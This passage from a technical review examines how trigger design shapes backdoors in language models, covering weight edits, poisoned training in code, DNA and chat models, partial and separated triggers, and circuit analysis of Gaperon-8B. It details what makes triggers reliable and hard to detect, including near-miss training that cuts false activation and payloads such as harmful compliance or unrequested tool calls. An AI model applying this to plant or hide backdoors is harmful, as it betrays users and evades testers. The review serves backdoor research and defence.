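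They also say that C⁻¹ magnifies the differences. It gives the most weight to directions in which ordinary keys hardly vary, so a small shift of the trigger's key in such a direction changes the output a lot. In their experiments, changing the prompt form shifted the edited output by about 26.1 units with C and 17.4 with the identity matrix. The 26.1-unit shift was enough to break an edit that stored several facts about one subject, which tolerated random noise of about 23.3 units. An edit that stored a single fact tolerated 92.9.

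A backdoor with one payload is more like the single-fact edit, which is evidence that key variation doesn't fully explain weak triggers. However, the comparison is generous, because random noise points in all directions, while a rank-one edit shifts the output only along the payload direction, where a shift can directly cancel the intended effect.

C⁻¹ thus reduces the effect on ordinary text but can make the edit more sensitive to context. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) argues that this conflict has a more basic cause, the use of internal activations as keys. It tested LLaMA-2 by adding long unrelated text, rephrasing the subject or shuffling the subject's tokens. It concludes that such keys cannot both match every version of the subject (robustness) and match nothing else (specificity). For a backdoor, poor robustness would lower the activation rate and poor specificity would raise the false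 activation rate.

### The same trigger with and without protection

Yin and colleagues' SteerEdit protects ordinary text more strictly than ROME does. ROME weights directions by C⁻¹, whereas SteerEdit confines the edit to directions that ordinary prompts hardly use. Yin and colleagues found that a small number of directions accounted for most of the variation in ordinary keys, which leaves many directions available for the edit. The protection is approximate because ordinary keys have small but nonzero components in those directions, and it may weaken on text unlike the sample used to define "ordinary".

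Yin and colleagues tested how much this constraint matters by removing it while keeping the trigger "cf", the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the StrongREJECT prompts. The table compares the result with the "here" edit and with two other methods they ran on the same model and prompts. "Utility retained" is the edited model's score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and arithmetic.

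| Edit | Trigger | Payload with trigger | Payload without trigger | Utility retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerEdit | cf | 53.5% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| SteerEdit without the constraint | cf | 65.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| SteerEdit | here | 65.9% | 61.3% | not reported |
| DualEdit | cf | 37.2% | 2.4% | 95.7% |
| ROME | cf | 26.5% | 3.5% | 85.9% |

Without the constraint, the activation rate rose by 12 points, but the gap between triggered and untriggered prompts shrank from 51.2 points to 1.8. The model also lost more than a third of its ordinary ability. Both edits used the trigger "cf", so leakage depends on the edit as well as the trigger word.

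On both payload rates, the unconstrained model with the rare trigger "cf" is within 2.4 points of the constrained model with the common trigger "here". That difference is too small to mean much, so the two models failed to practically the same degree. ROME and DualEdit, which protect ordinary text through C, leaked only 2.1 and 1.0 points above the clean model's 1.4%, compared with 0.9 points for SteerEdit. With this trigger, having some protection mattered far more than the kind of protection.

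The ablation is also relevant to the proposal to do without C. Without the constraint, SteerEdit's formula limits only the overall size of the weight change and treats all directions alike, much as the update of Liu and colleagues does. If the key of "cf" had been nearly perpendicular to ordinary keys, removing the constraint should have had little effect on false activation, which instead rose by 61.4 points. This is not a direct test, because SteerEdit changes several layers at once and aims at a different kind of output, but it is a good reason not to assume that what holds for named subjects also holds for triggers.

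The constraint did not fix the "here" edit, and the two-dimensional example suggests why. Suppose the edit may act only in the second direction, where ordinary keys are small. The common trigger (10, 1) has a component of 1 in that direction, so the edit must amplify it strongly to produce the full change. The same amplification applies to the ordinary key (8, 0.5), which receives 0.5/1 = 50% of the change. With the rare trigger (1, 3), the same key receives 0.5/3 ≈ 17%.

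SteerEdit's formula complicates this account because it penalises large weight changes, so a trigger that needs strong amplification may not get the full change. A strong enough penalty would have given "here" a weak backdoor with little leakage, but Yin and colleagues observed the opposite. Either the penalty was too weak to prevent the amplification, or the leakage of "here" has another cause.

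## Word frequency in poisoned training: code, DNA and chat models

When Yin and colleagues edited a model's weights to make the common word "here" a trigger, the payload appeared on most prompts, with or without the word. Poisoned training with a common trigger word tends to produce a weak backdoor instead, because the clean training data already contains many examples of what should follow that word.

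### Clean examples that contradict the payload

Suppose again that the payload is a switch from English to French. Clean examples that contain the trigger word continue in English, so training on them pushes the probability of French back down. This effect, called competing supervision, grows with the number of such examples.

A simple count gives an idea of its size. Let the training data contain N clean examples, n of which include the trigger word, and a poisoned examples. A model that could see only whether the word was present would learn to produce the payload after it with probability

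p = a / (a + n).

On inputs to which nobody has added the trigger, the payload would appear only where the word occurs by chance, at a rate of (n/N) × p. The results below are for 10,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones.

| Clean examples containing the word | Payload when the trigger is added | Payload on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 100% | 0% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 50% | 0.05% |
| 100 (1%) | 9.1% | 0.09% |
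| 7,735 (77.35%) | 0.13% | 0.10% |

As the trigger word becomes more common, activation falls sharply, but leakage, the rate at which the backdoor activates on ordinary inputs, never exceeds a/N, here 0.1%. By this calculation, a common word is a poor trigger because it rarely activates the backdoor.

Clean examples that contain the word thus limit activation, while those without it limit leakage.

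Real models also process the rest of the input. If the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones in some other way, a model can learn an exception that covers only the poisoned ones, and experiments on text classifiers suggest that this happens. In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) used single words as triggers in film reviews and looked for the smallest share of poisoned reviews that gave an activation rate above 90%. This share rose almost linearly with the share of reviews containing the word. The line they fitted as a lower bound has a slope of about 0.092, so 100 more clean reviews with the word required at least nine more poisoned ones.

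The simple count would predict a much weaker backdoor. The payload was the label "positive", which about half of the clean reviews already had, so perhaps 50 of those 100 reviews contradicted it. Nine poisoned reviews against 50 would give an activation rate of about 15%. The classifier must have used something besides the word's presence, possibly how poorly a randomly inserted word usually fits its sentence.

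A fixed position can also separate poisoned occurrences of the trigger from natural ones. Few clean reviews, for example, have "director" in exactly the position chosen for the trigger. With that word as the trigger and 0.5% of the reviews poisoned, the activation rate was 99.56% when its position was fixed and 22.85% when its position varied.

In other classifier experiments, rarer trigger words also activated the backdoor more often, but the size of the effect varied. *BadNL* (2020) reports only a slight advantage for rarer words, because activation was already close to 100% in most settings. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared four words of similar meaning at a fixed poisoning rate, and activation rose notably from "strong", the most frequent, to "vigorous", the rarest.

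### One changing word in a line of code

These comparisons involve few words, and a word such as "vigorous" may differ from "strong" in more than frequency. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tested many more words. They trained three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to write a short English summary of a Java function. The payload was a fixed, false summary. The trigger was a line of code that never runs but would print a one-word message if it did. Only the word in the message changed between experiments.

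They chose 96 six-letter words, each appearing in 0.1% to 1% of the training functions, and trained each of the three models separately for every word. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or 10 functions in a training set of 10,000. Each word therefore appeared in roughly 10 to 100 clean functions and 10 poisoned ones, which corresponds to the middle rows of the table above.

Rarer words tended to have higher activation rates, but the relation was weak. The correlation between frequency and activation was −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART, so a linear relation with frequency accounts for about 5%, 1% and 16% of the variation in activation rate between words. The CodeT5+ correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), and every word had an activation rate above 88% in that model, which left little variation to explain.

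That 88% is higher than the 9% to 50% predicted from the simple count, so CodeT5+ must have relied largely on the rest of the line, which stayed the same in every experiment and which ordinary functions would rarely contain in full. The template isolates the effect of one word but also weakens it, so a trigger consisting of the word alone would probably show a stronger frequency effect.

Wang and colleagues also tried six symbols that never occurred in the training data, all Greek letters or emojis. The activation rate was above the mean in 17 of the 18 experiments (six symbols in three models). This fits the idea of competing supervision, since no clean examples showed the symbols without the payload. But an emoji also stands out more in a line of Java than a six-letter English word does. Wang and colleagues had restricted the main comparison to lowercase words to avoid bias from unusual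 text, so the higher activation rates may be due to the symbols' strangeness as well as their rarity.

The evidence on false activation is weaker. Wang and colleagues conclude that rare words reduce it, but their reported correlations between word frequency and false activation are negative (−0.25 for CodeT5, −0.14 for CodeT5+ and −0.16 for PLBART), which would mean that more frequent words set off the payload by mistake less often. Only the CodeT5 correlation was statistically significant. The negative signs may be misprints, or the conclusion may be based on the unseen symbols, which caused no false activations in 16 of the 18 experiments and one in each of the other two.

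A negative correlation between word frequency and false activation could make sense, because clean functions containing the word teach the model that the word alone is not enough, and a more frequent word appears in more of them. In any case, the effect is tiny. A word with a frequency of 1% should appear in about 100 of the 10,000 test functions, so a model that responded to the word alone would have a false activation rate of about 1%. The average rate for CodeT5+ and PLBART was below 0.01%.

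### A rare DNA sequence made of common tokens

The changing word in the code experiments was rare both as a word and as part of the trigger. But a rare string can consist of common tokens. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, found such a case in models that predict DNA much as language models predict text. They poisoned the pre-training of two such models: GENERator, which reads DNA in blocks of six letters (6-mers), and a small version of Evo 2, which reads one letter at a time. The payload was a meaningless, repetitive continuation, such as a long run of the letter A.

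They tested three triggers in each model: a TATA box (a short motif that helps start the reading of many genes), a binding site for the protein CTCF, and a "nullomer", a sequence absent from every genome in the training data. Five of the six combinations eventually reached activation rates above 90%. The activation rate for the TATA box in GENERator never rose above the noise, even when 2% of the training samples were poisoned.

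GENERator splits this TATA-box trigger into two tokens, the second of which is ATATAT. That is the third most frequent 6-mer in its training data, with about 31 million occurrences. The model saw the poisoned trigger only about 27,000 times, which gives a ratio of

27,000 / 31,000,000 ≈ 0.00087,

or one poisoned occurrence for every 1,150 natural ones. The same ratio for the last token of the other two triggers was one to 224 for the CTCF site and one to 254 for the nullomer.

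The trigger as a whole had no such competition, because Koilakos and colleagues removed the combination of its two tokens from the clean data. Whenever both tokens appeared together in GENERator's training data, the payload followed. A model that took both into account could have learned this rule without contradicting any clean example. Yet poisoning raised the median probability of the payload's first token only from about 0.14% to 0.21%. With the CTCF trigger, it rose from about 0.05% to 99.9%.

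To explain the failure, Koilakos and colleagues replaced each token of the trigger in turn and measured how far the clean model's next prediction shifted. Replacing ATATAT shifted it by 0.295 nats (a unit of difference between two probability distributions), while replacing the first token shifted it by only 0.107. They conclude that GENERator predicts mostly from ATATAT, so the backdoor depends on changing what follows that token in general, and the natural examples of it overwhelm the poisoned ones. The natural examples are also largely consistent, because ATATAT is usually followed by another ATATAT in natural DNA. Replacing any one of the nullomer's four tokens shifted the prediction by 0.64 to 1.12 nats, so the model had several rare tokens to predict from.

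The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The measurements show which tokens the clean model uses, but the question is which tokens it could learn to use during poisoning. A model that looked only at the last token would fail at a ratio of one to 224, so the CTCF trigger must have worked partly through its other tokens. It has three tokens and the nullomer has four, whereas the failed trigger has two. The number of tokens may have mattered as much as the frequency of the last one, and one failed trigger isn't enough to separate the two effects.

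The last token of the CTCF trigger occurs on the order of a million times, so it is at most about thirty times rarer than ATATAT. In one passage, Koilakos and colleagues describe it as "three orders of magnitude rarer", but that is the gap in frequency rank.

In Evo 2, the most useful comparison, each token is a single letter, and each of the four letters of DNA makes up a large share of the data. The TATA box still activated the payload in all 50 test prompts that placed it in real DNA, so a common last token is not enough to block a backdoor. A model that reads single letters must combine many of them to predict anything, which probably makes it easier to learn an exception for one particular sequence. The two models also differ in size, design and training data, so this is not a controlled test of how DNA is split into tokens.

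The frequency of a whole string is therefore a poor guide to competing supervision. The relevant frequency is that of the tokens on which the model bases its prediction, which need not be the last ones or the rare ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) showed this with classifiers that flag malicious prompts. The trigger was a reference to an internet standard, beginning "per RFC". In a Qwen model the backdoor came to depend on the rare token "RFC", but in Llama 3.2 1B it depended on "per". Once the Llama backdoor was fully established, the payload appeared on 90% of prompts with an added opening phrase that began with "per", compared with 5% for other openings.

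Using a common token as the trigger blocked the backdoor in GENERator but made it imprecise in the Llama model. The number of counterexamples may explain the difference. "Per" is a common English word, but few prompts begin with it, and the clean training set had only 546 examples, so hardly any of them would have taught the Llama model that an opening "per" is harmless.

### Leakage in fine-tuned chat models

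The largest set of measurements for chat models comes from *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models based on six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its only single-token trigger is "pls", the informal spelling of "please"; the other triggers are phrases, a writing style or a topic. The study therefore can't compare words of different frequency, but it does show how much a short trigger leaks after ordinary fine-tuning.

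Most poisoned instructions also appeared in the training data as counterexamples, without the trigger and followed by a normal answer. To test for leakage, the researchers gave the finished models harmful requests without the trigger and counted how often the models complied. Hughes, Xing and colleagues write in a summary on the forum LessWrong that most models showed no leakage with the single-token trigger. *ToxScreen* identifies two exceptions, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The table shows the paper's rates for two payloads, compliance with harmful requests and a strongly negative tone.

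| Model | Compliance without trigger | Compliance with trigger | Negative tone without trigger | Negative tone with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% | 2% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% | 1% | 85% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% | 1% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% | 3% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% | 1% | 8% |

Each figure comes from the strongest backdoor for that model and payload. Some of these backdoors respond to a set of related names instead of "pls", so the 23% and 45% may not come from the single-token trigger. The figures are also raw rates, without the clean models' rates subtracted. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned a matching clean model for every configuration and report that, apart from the two exceptions, untriggered rates stayed close to the clean models' rates. But they don't give the clean rates beside these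 figures, so it is unclear how much of Gemma's 45% the backdoor caused.

The same two models hardly leaked when the payload was a negative tone. Even a clean chat model sometimes complies but rarely answers an ordinary question with despair, so a small disturbance is much more likely to show up as compliance.

Testing a backdoored model without any trigger can also fail to show that many other tokens activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to prompts for the backdoored models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token led to compliance on 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model backdoored to label harmful prompts "safe", 97% of the random tokens changed the label. For the same base model and payload, the reported rate with no added token was 1%. If both figures describe the same backdoor, it appeared precise in the ordinary leakage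 test but responded to almost any extra token.

Hughes and colleagues interpret the effect as a general weakness to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The training data suggests a more specific cause. The counterexamples were the same instructions with nothing added, so they fit both the rule "respond to 'pls'" and the rule "respond to any odd addition". To learn which rule is right, the model would need clean examples with *other* odd additions. Near-trigger tests such as those of Souly and colleagues would show which rule it had learned.

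### How often users would meet the trigger by accident

Word counts from chat data allow an estimate of how often users would set off even a perfectly precise backdoor by chance. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted the share of English conversation rounds containing various words in three collections, UltraChat, ChatAlpaca and WildChat. In UltraChat, "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, occurs in a fraction 0.000079 of rounds. The expected number of accidental encounters in a million rounds is therefore

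0.000079 × 1,000,000 = 79.

The table gives the same calculation for other words.

| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 995,298 | 949,167 | 931,550 |
| explain | 56,717 | 54,984 | 52,700 |
| python | 9,629 | 14,224 | 39,435 |
| dormant | 569 | 201 | 1,929 |
| petrichor | 79 | 0 | 42 |

The estimates for "the" and "explain" agree well across the collections, but "dormant" is almost ten times as frequent in WildChat as in ChatAlpaca. For a rare word, the choice of collection can matter as much as the choice between two similar words. The zero for "petrichor" in ChatAlpaca doesn't mean that users would never write it, because the collection appears to be small. ChatAlpaca's smallest nonzero value in the published table is 24 per million, presumably a single round, which implies only about 42,000 rounds in total.

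These counts probably include the model's replies, because short user messages alone would not contain "the" 99.5% of the time. If so, the counts are too high for a backdoor that responds only to the user's words.

Multiplying the trigger's frequency by its activation rate gives the number of times the payload would appear. With a French payload and an activation rate of 90%, "petrichor" would cause about 71 unexpected switches to French per million rounds. A payload that appears only on harmful requests would be much harder to notice, because the trigger and a harmful request would have to occur together.

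Ordinary testing would rarely find the word. If rounds are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in m rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.000079)^m.

The word has about a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 200 rounds, and that chance reaches 50% only after nearly 8,800 rounds. But in a service that handles a million daily rounds, the word would appear about 79 times a day.

Leakage in the strict sense adds to these encounters and may exceed them without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 test functions, so one false activation equals a rate of 100 per million, more than the 79 for "petrichor". Even zero false activations in 10,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 300 per million, at 95% confidence. For a very rare trigger, tests of this size can't show whether users would see the payload more often through leakage or through chance use of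 the word.

A rare trigger word is less likely to appear by accident, and fewer clean training examples contain it and compete with the backdoor. However, a rare word stands out in the training data when it recurs across the poisoned examples, and *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that backdoors with more frequent trigger words carry over better when one model learns from another's outputs.

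The exposure calculation also assumes that the model responds only to the whole trigger. For Lelle's Llama model, the calculation should instead use the share of prompts that begin with "per", which is bound to be higher than the frequency of the full reference to an internet standard.

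## Long triggers, partial matches and substitute words

Few users will type a long trigger, such as a particular fourteen-word sentence, by chance, but they may well type parts of it. If those parts also activate the backdoor, the payload may appear more often than the full trigger does.

### A sentence that also worked in part

Before chat models became common, researchers often used a long, neutral sentence as the trigger, because a string such as "cf" looks out of place in ordinary prose. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested one such sentence on BERT, a language model they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", and the payload was one fixed label. They inserted all or part of the sentence into reviews that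 should have received the other label, and counted how often the model gave the payload label.

| Inserted text | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% | 89.76 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% | 87.51 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% | 85.95 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% | 33.82 |

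Two of the parts, those ending in "with my friends" and "last weekend", worked almost as well as the whole sentence. The third, ending in "at a nearby cinema", was much weaker, although at nine words it is the longest. All three begin with "I have watched this movie", so the model evidently relied more on the first two endings than on the third.

Yang and colleagues turned this test into a measure, the false triggered rate (FTR). The tester inserts a part S of the trigger into reviews whose correct label differs from the payload label, and FTR(S) is the share of those reviews that then receive the payload label. The FTR of the whole trigger is the average of FTR(S) over parts that people might plausibly write. Yang and colleagues used five parts per trigger. This average depends on which parts the tester finds plausible, and it can hide a wide spread, such as the 55 points between the strongest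 and weakest parts in the table.

The FTR is the chance that the payload activates when an input contains part of the trigger, while the false activation rate is measured on ordinary inputs. An estimate of accidental activations based on the FTR must therefore also include how often that part occurs. If one negative review in 10,000 contained "I have watched this movie with my friends", 100 of a million negative reviews would contain it, and the backdoor would change the labels of about 88 of those 100, even though the full trigger sentence might not appear in any of the million.

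A simple scoring rule reproduces the pattern in the table. Give each part of the trigger a weight wᵢ, and let the payload appear when the parts present in the input add up to at least a threshold θ:

Σ wᵢ ≥ θ.

If the opening has weight 4, "with my friends" 3, "last weekend" 3 and "at a nearby cinema" 1, the full sentence scores 11. With a threshold of θ = 6, the opening plus either "with my friends" or "last weekend" scores 7 and activates the backdoor. The opening plus "at a nearby cinema" scores only 5, which is too low. The real model has no sharp threshold, since the weakest part still activated the backdoor on 39.59% of reviews.

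Under this rule, ordinary poisoned training does not determine how much of the trigger is needed. Most clean reviews score close to 0 and the poisoned ones score 11, so almost any threshold θ between them fits the training data. Near-miss examples, which contain most of the trigger but keep their correct label, narrow the range of possible thresholds. A review that lacks only the cinema phrase scores 10, so if the model learns to label it correctly, θ must be above 10 and only the full sentence will activate the backdoor.

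Yang and colleagues tested this idea with a backdoor that required three words from the sentence, "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". Its training data included texts with only two of the three words, which should not activate it. The table compares this backdoor with the ordinary sentence backdoor on three sets of reviews (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp) and two sets of online comments that the model checked for toxic language.

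| Dataset | Activation, sentence | FTR, sentence | Activation, with near misses | FTR, with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.97% | 63.85% | 95.66% | 8.35% |
| Amazon | 99.50% | 55.23% | 99.98% | 4.11% |
| Yelp | 98.54% | 72.02% | 97.18% | 5.50% |
| Twitter | 99.98% | 88.00% | 99.97% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw | 99.49% | 99.23% | 98.50% | 10.27% |

The FTR fell by 51 to 89 points, and the activation rate hardly changed. On IMDB, the remaining FTR of 8.35% is only about two points above the rate at which a clean model gives the payload label. The near misses may not be the only cause of the drop in FTR, because the second backdoor also depended on separate words instead of a fixed sentence, and Yang and colleagues let training change only a small part of the model. They did not test each of these changes separately.

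They also looked at how each model distributed its attention over the words. In the sentence backdoor, attention concentrated on the trigger sentence and stayed high on the remaining words when part of it was missing. In the backdoor with near misses, attention went mostly to "friends" when all three words were present, and looked normal when one of the other two was missing. This fits the idea that the second model learned a stricter condition, though attention shows only where a model draws information from and doesn't prove what decided the label.

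The stricter backdoor required all three trigger words but not a particular sentence. Yang and colleagues wrote three new sentences containing "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" in different orders, and activation stayed between 95.70% and 95.80%.

### Triggers of one to five words

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured the effect of length more directly. They fine-tuned three chat models that can call tools such as web search. The payload was a sequence of tool calls the user had not requested. Each trigger was a set of one to five ordinary keywords from one field (livestreaming, medicine or education), and the words could appear anywhere in the query. For each configuration, they tested 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 general queries without it. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B; the activation rates are for livestreaming keywords.

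| Words in trigger | Activation rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 0.1% |

Activation was above 94% for every model, field and trigger length, and it rose with each increase in length in all nine combinations of model and field. Most of the fall in false activation came from adding a second word. A rate of 1.2% is about 60 of the 5,000 queries, and 0.3% is about 15. The drop from 0.2% to 0.1% is about five queries and could be chance.

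Most of the 60 activations were probably leakage, because the one-word triggers that Zhang and Pei list are specialised terms, including the name of a drug, which general queries would hardly ever contain. Adding a second word therefore probably made the backdoor more precise, although some of the fall in activations might reflect how rarely several keywords occur together.

The rise in activation with longer triggers suggests that each keyword adds evidence, as in the scoring rule. If the model had to find every keyword separately, longer triggers should fail more often, because there are more words to miss. If keywords do add up this way, four of the five words might also be enough. General queries can't test this, because they almost never contain four livestreaming keywords. A trigger of n words has 2ⁿ − 2 non-empty incomplete versions, which is 2 for a two-word trigger and 30 for a five-word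 trigger, and the false activation rates in the table cover almost none of them.

In another experiment, part of a three-word trigger activated the backdoor much less often than part of the cinema sentence did. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) used the trigger "tell me seriously" in FLAN-T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters that labelled film reviews. At the end of a review, the full phrase had an activation rate of 99.23%, and "seriously" alone had 20.94%. A model fine-tuned without poisoned examples gave the payload label to 9.87% of reviews with the full phrase. Subtracting that baseline leaves about 89 percentage points for the phrase and 11 for the single word.

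The two results are compatible because the parts of the cinema sentence kept at least half its words, whereas "seriously" is one word of a three-word trigger. Raghuram and colleagues also tried longer triggers and found that activation could improve as more of the original words remained.

Activation rose with trigger length in Zhang and Pei's models, but in edited models the phrase "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" activated the backdoor less often than "cf". One possible reason is how the backdoors were planted. Zhang and Pei's models saw thousands of examples for each trigger, and training could also change the attention weights, which an edit to the feed-forward layers does not change.

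Another difference is that Zhang and Pei's keywords fit the topic of the query, while the abstract phrase is unrelated to the request around it. Gaperon-8B's Latin trigger is just as unrelated to the English text before it, yet the model switches to French 98.9% of the time. This suggests that an unrelated phrase can be a reliable trigger if the model learns it in training.

A third difference is the payload. Once a model has made the tool calls, it has delivered the whole payload, whereas much of the long phrase's weakness in edited models came from replies that began to comply and then stopped complying. None of these studies tested "cf" and the long phrase in models poisoned with the same payload, a test that would show how much the planting method matters.

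### How Gaperon-8B recognises a nine-token phrase

Gaperon-8B's tokeniser splits the three Latin words of its trigger into nine tokens. The model predicts the next token from its internal state at the last position in the text. When the text ends with the trigger, the last position holds the ninth token, and only attention can bring information about the other eight to that position.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces this flow with activation patching. The researchers first run the model on text with the trigger and store its internal states. They then replace the trigger's tokens with random noise, which makes the model continue in English. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one of the stored states and measure how far the output moves back towards French. Let L be the average score that the model gives to a set of French tokens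 minus the average for a set of English ones. Then

recovery = (L-restored − L-noise) / (L-trigger − L-noise) × 100%.

The median L was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A restored state that raised L to 2.3 would have a recovery of (2.3 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9) = 50%.

The researchers divide the process into three phases:

1. **Assembly, mainly in layers 3 to 7 of 32.** Attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer, collect information from the trigger's tokens at the last position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%.
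2. **Transport, up to the second-last layer.** The signal stays at the last position, and no feed-forward part in these layers adds to it. Probes, simple classifiers that the researchers trained to recognise French or English from the model's internal state, classify the text as English through most of the later middle layers.
3. **Readout, in the last layer.** The feed-forward part converts the signal into higher scores for French tokens. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

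The timing of the assembly is less certain than the three phases suggest. Noise often made the model write garbage, so the researchers repeated some tests with common English words in place of the trigger tokens. The two methods agreed within about three points from layer 7 onwards. But at layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. The researchers attribute the gap to damage that the noise did to later steps, but it could also mean that much of the assembly happens before layer 4.

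Attention in layer 17 also contributed about 22% of the effect, with a large margin of error, but the researchers could not determine its role. If it reads the trigger's tokens a second time, then the last position does not yet hold all the information needed to switch to French after layer 7. It does by layer 28, since corrupting the other eight trigger positions from that layer on had almost no effect, while corrupting the last one removed the switch. However, the model makes every prediction from the last position, so corrupting it can also harm ordinary text.

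The study describes the hidden signal as "orthogonal" to the model's normal representation of French, meaning that it points in an unrelated direction. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the signal exists. In layers 16 to 29, the normal difference between French and English had no consistent direction across the 30 sentence pairs used to measure it, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes do show that a detector trained on ordinary French would miss the signal.

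Reordering the trigger gives the best idea of what the model responds to. With the three Latin words in their original order, the success rate was 98.9%. Four of the five other orders of the intact words still reached 96.2% to 96.6%, and only the full reversal fell to 69.8%. When the researchers instead shuffled all nine tokens, only 12% of the texts favoured French, compared with 98% with the trigger intact.

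Their explanation is that the attention heads first build each word from its tokens, which depends on token order, and then add the three words together, which doesn't depend on word order. Pure addition would make all six word orders equally effective, so the reversal shows that the model keeps some information about word order. The two-step account fits the success rates, but the circuit measurements compare the original trigger only with shuffled tokens, and nobody has traced the rearranged words through the network. The study also doesn't report what happens when one of the three words is missing, which would show whether all three are necessary.

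*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a companion study of Gaperon models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, also found that information about the trigger forms in early layers. It compared the heads that process the trigger with those that normally determine the output language. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two groups, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two groups of ten heads would have this much overlap if they shared between three (3/17 ≈ 0.18) and six (6/14 ≈ 0.43).

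*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* concludes that the backdoor reuses existing parts of the model instead of forming a new circuit. "Partly reuses" would be more accurate, because at the lower end of the range most of the trigger heads are not shared. Even partial reuse could help explain why the backdoor tolerates changes in word order, since the shared heads had to handle many different sentences before they could serve the backdoor. Both studies cover one family of models and triggers planted during pre-training, and a backdoor added by brief fine-tuning may work differently.

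### Pulling the words apart

The Latin words stayed next to each other when they were rearranged. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a trigger whose words were separated. They trained LLaMA-3.2-3B on classification tasks to output a fixed wrong label when the trigger "James Bond" appeared, then inserted 1 to 20 unrelated words between "James" and "Bond" at test time.

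They also trained models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers. In one model, the added triggers were names such as "Jim Bar", which the original model represents similarly to "James Bond". In another, they were less similar to "James Bond". The table shows the activation rates.

| Test input | "James Bond" only | With similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
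| James Bond | 86.76% | 88.16% | 88.21% |
| 1 word between | 74.28% | 89.09% | 70.34% |
| 2 words between | 50.00% | 89.78% | 51.12% |
| 3 words between | 45.14% | 87.21% | 48.73% |
| 20 words between | 43.72% | 86.43% | 45.73% |
| "James" alone | 42.73% | 70.90% | 43.00% |
| "Bond" alone | 40.76% | 51.81% | 44.81% |

The models also gave the wrong label to about 20% of inputs with the unrelated phrase "Tom Jerry", which serves as a baseline for these rates. Above that baseline, "James" alone adds about 23 points in the model with one trigger, "Bond" alone adds 21, and the complete phrase adds 67, more than the two words' separate effects combined. With 20 words in between, the pair adds only 24 points, about the same as "James" alone. The simple scoring rule can't explain this drop, because it would give the pair the same score at any distance. The model must also have learned that the words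 appear next to each other.

Word order mattered too. Sivapiromrat and colleagues report that "Bond James" worked much less well than "James Bond", whereas the only reordering that weakened Gaperon's Latin trigger was a full reversal. The number of words may explain part of this difference, because swapping the words of a two-word trigger always reverses it completely.

Training with similar triggers almost removed the effect of distance. The additional poisoned examples can't be the main reason, because the model trained with less similar triggers also had them and behaved much like the model with one trigger. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that similar triggers reinforce each other and that the model learns what they have in common. But while the model trained with similar triggers responded more reliably to separated words, it also responded more often to single words. "James" alone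 activated it on 70.90% of inputs, so text about any James would often get the wrong label.

Zhang and Pei's keyword triggers also worked when other words separated them. This is easier to explain, because their training examples placed the keywords in many different positions, so nothing in training taught the model that they had to be adjacent.

### Real substitutes and fragments

A substitute replaces part of the trigger instead of leaving it out, as a fragment does. Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested substitutes by changing "James" to "Jim" or "Bond" to "Bind" in models trained only on "James Bond". Activation fell but remained notable. They attribute the remaining activation to the model's similar internal representations of the old and new words. A simpler explanation may be that "Jim Bond" still contains "Bond", which activated the backdoor on 40.76% of inputs on its own. The substitute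 contributes something only if the altered phrase activates the backdoor more often than the unchanged word alone.

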